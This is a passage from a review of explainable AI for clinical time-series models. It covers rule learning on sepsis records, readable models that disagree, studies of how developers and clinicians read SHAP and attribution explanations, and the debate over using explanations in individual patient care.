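Kuang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Latent Causal Rules*, learn if-then rules from the order of events, without first training a network. They used records of 4,074 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and noted when each of 28 measurements first became abnormal in the 48 hours before urine output dropped. One resulting rule is that urine output falls after heart rate, urea and white blood cells become abnormal, in that order.

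The method models the rate at which the target event occurs. Each rule $h$ has a weight $\gamma_h$, and if that rule is responsible for an event, the rate equals $\gamma_h$ once the rule's condition is true. If no rule is responsible, the event occurs at a constant background rate. Since the records don't show which rule was responsible, the method alternates between estimating how likely each rule is to be responsible for each event and adjusting the rules and their weights to fit those estimates.

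Suppose rule 1 explains half of all events, rule 2 explains 30% and the background rate explains the remaining 20%. For one patient, the timing of the event has a likelihood of 0.3 under rule 1, 0.1 under rule 2 and 0.05 under the background rate. Multiplying each share by its likelihood gives 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total gives the probability that each one explains the event, which is 79%, 16% and 5%. The software then counts this event mostly towards rule 1 when it updates the rules. The same calculation explains each patient's event using the global rules, which reverses the usual order of building a global summary from individual explanations.

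The rules predicted the time of the drop in urine output with an average error of 2.37 hours, about three minutes less than the 2.42 hours of the best neural network in the comparison. Every window ends with a drop, so the test measures how well a model predicts when the drop happens, not whether a patient will have one. A rule from such data can't serve as an alarm until someone has checked how often its condition is true in patients whose urine output stays normal.

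The rules also don't show whether a measurement is too high or too low, which doctors need to know. Any value outside the normal range counts as abnormal, so "abnormal heart rate" covers both 50 and 130 beats a minute. The limits come from standard reference ranges, so the method doesn't learn at what level a measurement starts to matter.

Kuang and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 artificial sequences with 30 candidate variables. When there was only one true rule, they recovered it exactly. When there were four, they recovered one exactly, and the others contained an extra variable or a wrong one. The hospital data had about as many variables but only a fifth as many sequences, and nobody knows how many true rules there are. Some of the published rules may therefore contain a variable that doesn't belong.

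Doctors reviewed the hospital rules and found them sensible. Kuang and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the same patients and explained it with DynaMask, one patient at a time. They criticise the result for leaving out heart rate and for suggesting, against medical knowledge, that abnormal sodium would have restored a patient's urine output. But DynaMask explains the network, which may not have used heart rate or may have learned something wrong about sodium. If so, the explanation would be correct and a useful warning. The comparison shows that the rules agree better with medical knowledge, but this agreement does not measure faithfulness. The paper's title suggests that the rules are causal, but agreement with medical knowledge does not make them so, since the asthma pattern also came from real associations in patients' records.

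### Readable models that disagree

A readable model describes itself exactly, so faithfulness is not in doubt. The usual reply to its supporters is that another model could fit the data equally well and have a different description. Suppose everyone with asthma uses an inhaler and nobody else does. Three additive models could then assign these effects on the log odds of death:

| Model | Asthma | Inhaler | Total for a patient with both | Total after an editor deletes the asthma term |
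|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third | +0.30 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.80 |

All three models make identical predictions. A doctor who read the first would notice the problem at once. The third would look reassuring because asthma appears to raise the risk, and deleting its asthma term would make the predictions for these patients even more dangerous. Training methods that penalise large effects make the third model unlikely, but a common version of that penalty favours the second, where deleting the asthma term removes only half of the problem. Readers therefore have to examine related inputs together, as they do with SHAP values.

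Johnson and colleagues observed a milder form of this. Their method found the same 15 key summaries from different starting values and different splits of the data, but the time windows sometimes depended on the starting values. They advise users to set the starting windows using medical knowledge. The finding that low consciousness raises the predicted risk is therefore fairly stable, but the exact time window, such as "since hour 5", may not be. Small decision trees can vary more, as the comparison of thousands of nearly optimal trees showed.

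This weakens claims about what the data show, but it matters less for a hospital that wants to know what its own model does. The hospital can keep one fitted model, read every term and compare the terms after each retraining. With a neural network, it would first have to work out whether a new explanation reflects a change in the network or an error in the explanation method.

Being readable doesn't make a model work at other hospitals either. The three-marker rule for COVID-19 was a small, easy-to-follow decision tree, but it failed validation in the Netherlands. But a second hospital can use a readable model to see what to check. For example, the asthma effect depends on doctors treating pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively than other pneumonia patients, and the hospital can find out whether its own doctors do that before using the model.

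## How developers and clinicians read the explanations

Developers use summaries of a model to look for faults before a hospital installs it, and clinicians use explanations to decide how much to trust a prediction. Researchers have studied both groups, but often with few participants and seldom with hourly hospital data.

### Four rankings of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used tools such as SHAP. Half of the developers had worked with medical data. All ten had at some point ranked features by mean absolute attribution, for instance to check that a model relied on sensible inputs or to tell colleagues what it had learned. Some of them knew that this average undervalues rare features with a large effect.

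Seven of the ten then took part in a second round of interviews. Three examined a survival model trained on a health survey, and four examined a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They first saw the usual bar chart and plots of the individual scores, then three more bar charts that ranked the same features by the range of their scores, by a "typical range" that ignores the top and bottom 5%, and by how often each feature was among a person's top three.

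An invented example with SHAP values shows how much the choice can matter. One finding adds 40 points of risk in 2% of patients, who each get a score of +39.2, while all the others get −0.8. Another finding adds 3.1 points in half of the patients, so the scores are +1.55 with it and −1.55 without it:

| Summary of the scores, in points | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 1.6 |
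| Range | 40 | 3.1 |
| Typical range | 0 | 3.1 |

The real models had similar discrepancies. In the income model, capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked ranked lower but were in the top three for 34%.

Three participants looked for features that ranked high in every chart, and five investigated features whose rank changed from chart to chart. One of them noticed a group of people in the health survey with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant the values were missing or mistyped.

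The extra charts also made participants less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. With the usual chart, most had described the model in terms of three to five features. One participant said the new charts "broadened my confidence intervals" on each feature's importance. The plots of individual scores had contained much of the same information from the start but had not prevented overconfidence.

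However, every participant saw the usual chart first, so some of the doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. The interviews also didn't measure whether participants' descriptions of the model became more accurate. Participants worried about how long four charts would take to read, and one said that people under pressure at work could easily skip the extra ones.

### Inferring a general fault from single cases

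People can also try to work out how a model behaves from explanations of individual predictions. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared people's estimates of how well they could generalise with their test results. In its preliminary results, people who saw Shapley explanations overestimated their ability, while people who saw a transparent model generalised much better. The Shapley group also wrongly believed that the scores showed which input to change to change the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores can't show this in general.

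The choice of cases also affects how well people understand a model. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, participants found SHAP explanations harder to understand for cases close to the model's decision boundary. In a hospital, these would be the patients just above or below the alarm threshold. Participants predicted the model's decisions more accurately after studying more cases and more varied ones, which supports methods that deliberately select different kinds of patients.

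An auditor has to notice faults that nobody has mentioned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models to test whether explanations reveal such faults. For one model, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty". In other models, the misleading cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

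Attribution maps usually marked the tag when the X-ray contained one, but they also marked it, less strongly, for networks that did not rely on it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, Integrated Gradients maps from the faulty network scored 0.67 against a map that marked only the tag, and maps from a sound network scored 0.46. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

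Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The median ratings were:

| Shown with the predictions | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
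|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw explanations rated the faulty models one point lower than those who saw none. Their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject the models. The training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only people who were warned and saw scores for named concepts, which could include the cue itself, rejected the faulty model.

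Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but do not reliably reveal an unknown one. They say it is unclear whether this applies to time series. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods, but it evaluates the explanations themselves and does not test whether people notice the fault.

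Some cues in hospital records are easier to recognise than others. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. A doctor who saw this in an explanation would understand at once that the visit doesn't cause the death and that the prediction could fail if visiting habits changed. A network's reliance on gaps between lactate tests would be harder to detect, because its attribution map might show only high scores for lactate.

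A clinician interviewed by Eini Porat and colleagues suspected a general flaw in the heart rate model, which is a small encouraging sign for time series. The interviewers had asked open questions about the model's behaviour, but three participants are too few to show how often clinicians would notice such a flaw.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger, randomised experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Half saw only a model's predictions, and half also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray regions behind each prediction.

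Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model. With one, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
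| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models did far more harm than the accurate ones did good, and explanations prevented little of that harm. The difference of about two points in the bottom row could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the whole loss.

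This experiment used still images, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to recognise a pattern. With a heat map over the bones, the reader also has to work out that the model is responding to age. An explanation of a hospital record could list "age 84", which might be easier to question. But age is a real risk factor for many illnesses, so a clinician might accept it as a good reason even when the model gave it far too much weight.

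Studies of models without a deliberate bias have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw attribution maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

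In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for diseased and healthy cases) was 83.8% for those who saw explanations and 79.1% for those who saw only predictions. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A radiologist can check an explanation that highlights a suspected lesion by looking at that part of the image. An intensive-care doctor can similarly check the chart for a rise in lactate, but this confirms only that lactate rose, not that the model weighted it correctly.

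Studies of explanations for patient records often ask clinicians to rate the explanations instead of measuring the clinicians' decisions. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5. The paper warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit. The clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* also judged how useful the explanations would be for clinical action, but they compared written texts and did not use them to treat patients.

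Ratings would be more informative with a control that includes wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included them in ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. If doctors rate shuffled explanations as highly as real ones, or change their doses just as much, their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

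### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an unexpected alarm from a model that updates each patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes. These clinicians wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own judgement and to be able to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

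They asked for several kinds of information:

- the variables that drove the prediction, both for this patient and for the whole population
- the change in the patient's condition that led to the prediction
- how certain the model was, so that the software could hold back doubtful alarms
- what the model did not know, such as part of the patient's history.

Methods such as DeltaSHAP, which explain why a risk has just changed, come closer to meeting the second request than a map of one prediction does. The clinicians saw little use for examples of similar patients, because they have no time to study them in intensive care. They also noted that patients with similar outcomes may have had very different illnesses.

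An explanation also has to help clinicians decide what to do next. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that listing age is not useful if doctors would do the same for patients of any age, even when age is important to the model. But omitting such a feature can make the explanation less faithful to the model. In the Danish trauma model, age had one of the largest scores, so a list without it would be shorter and more practical but would give a misleading account of the prediction.

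Tonekaboni and colleagues add that explanations should change when predictions change, but not when developers change only the model's design. Yadav and Subbian compared attention weights across 1,000 retrained networks, and the weights did not meet this standard.

These interviews are a useful guide to what clinicians want, but not to what would improve their decisions. Most participants already knew about clinical machine learning, and none was using the imagined alarm. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), a similar study in Bristol, invited seven intensive-care doctors and nurses. Staffing problems kept it from recruiting any consultants, the most senior doctors. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, cardiovascular staff asked for a more dynamic view of changes over time. They also liked SHAP explanations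 that matched their expectations, so a wrong prediction could be more persuasive if its listed reasons were familiar.

People may also misjudge how explanations affect them. According to *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, Nagendran and colleagues found that AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding explanations did not increase its influence. Doctors' reports of how much the explanations had influenced them were unrelated to the actual influence.

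### The dispute over individual care

Some researchers think that explanations should not be used to justify decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam hold that current methods can help people examine a model in general but not judge a single prediction, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025). A doctor often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient and has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi also worries that explanations make AI seem more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

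Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model has recognised a kidney or is responding to something else in the same place. Glucose and body mass index, unlike a single pixel, have a meaning of their own, so a doctor may be able to judge whether a prediction is sensible when the explanation highlights them. The doctor can then weigh the prediction against other evidence, as doctors already do when a scan and a blood test conflict.

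This is a good reason not to apply the *JAMA* result directly to hospital records. But a high attribution score for lactate can reflect the decision to order the test rather than its result. An explanation would have to separate the two before a doctor could judge it in the way Cinà and colleagues describe.

The asthma pattern shows how an explanation could help with one patient. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the hypothetical case of a doctor deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia. If the doctor learns that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and knows that patients with asthma usually received intensive treatment, the doctor can disregard the low prediction. The explanation doesn't supply that medical knowledge, and a doctor who lacked it might be reassured by the low score.

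Other critics argue that clinical trials should decide whether a hospital uses a model, since doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but they think developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial begins. They compare AI with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. They also concede that users misread explanations, but they propose better training and note that researchers still use significance tests even though many people misuse them.

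The case for examining a model's general behavior also has difficulties. In the study by Okeson and colleagues, experienced developers drew overly simple conclusions from a standard bar chart. The distinction between studying one patient and studying the whole population is also less sharp in practice, because a problem in one explanation can prompt a wider check. Cinà and colleagues want clinicians to report such problems. A doctor who saw a priest's visit at the top of a patient's explanation could alert the developers, who could then test how much the model relies on such visits across all patients. But a doctor who saw lactate there would probably report nothing, even if the model was responding only to the test having been ordered.
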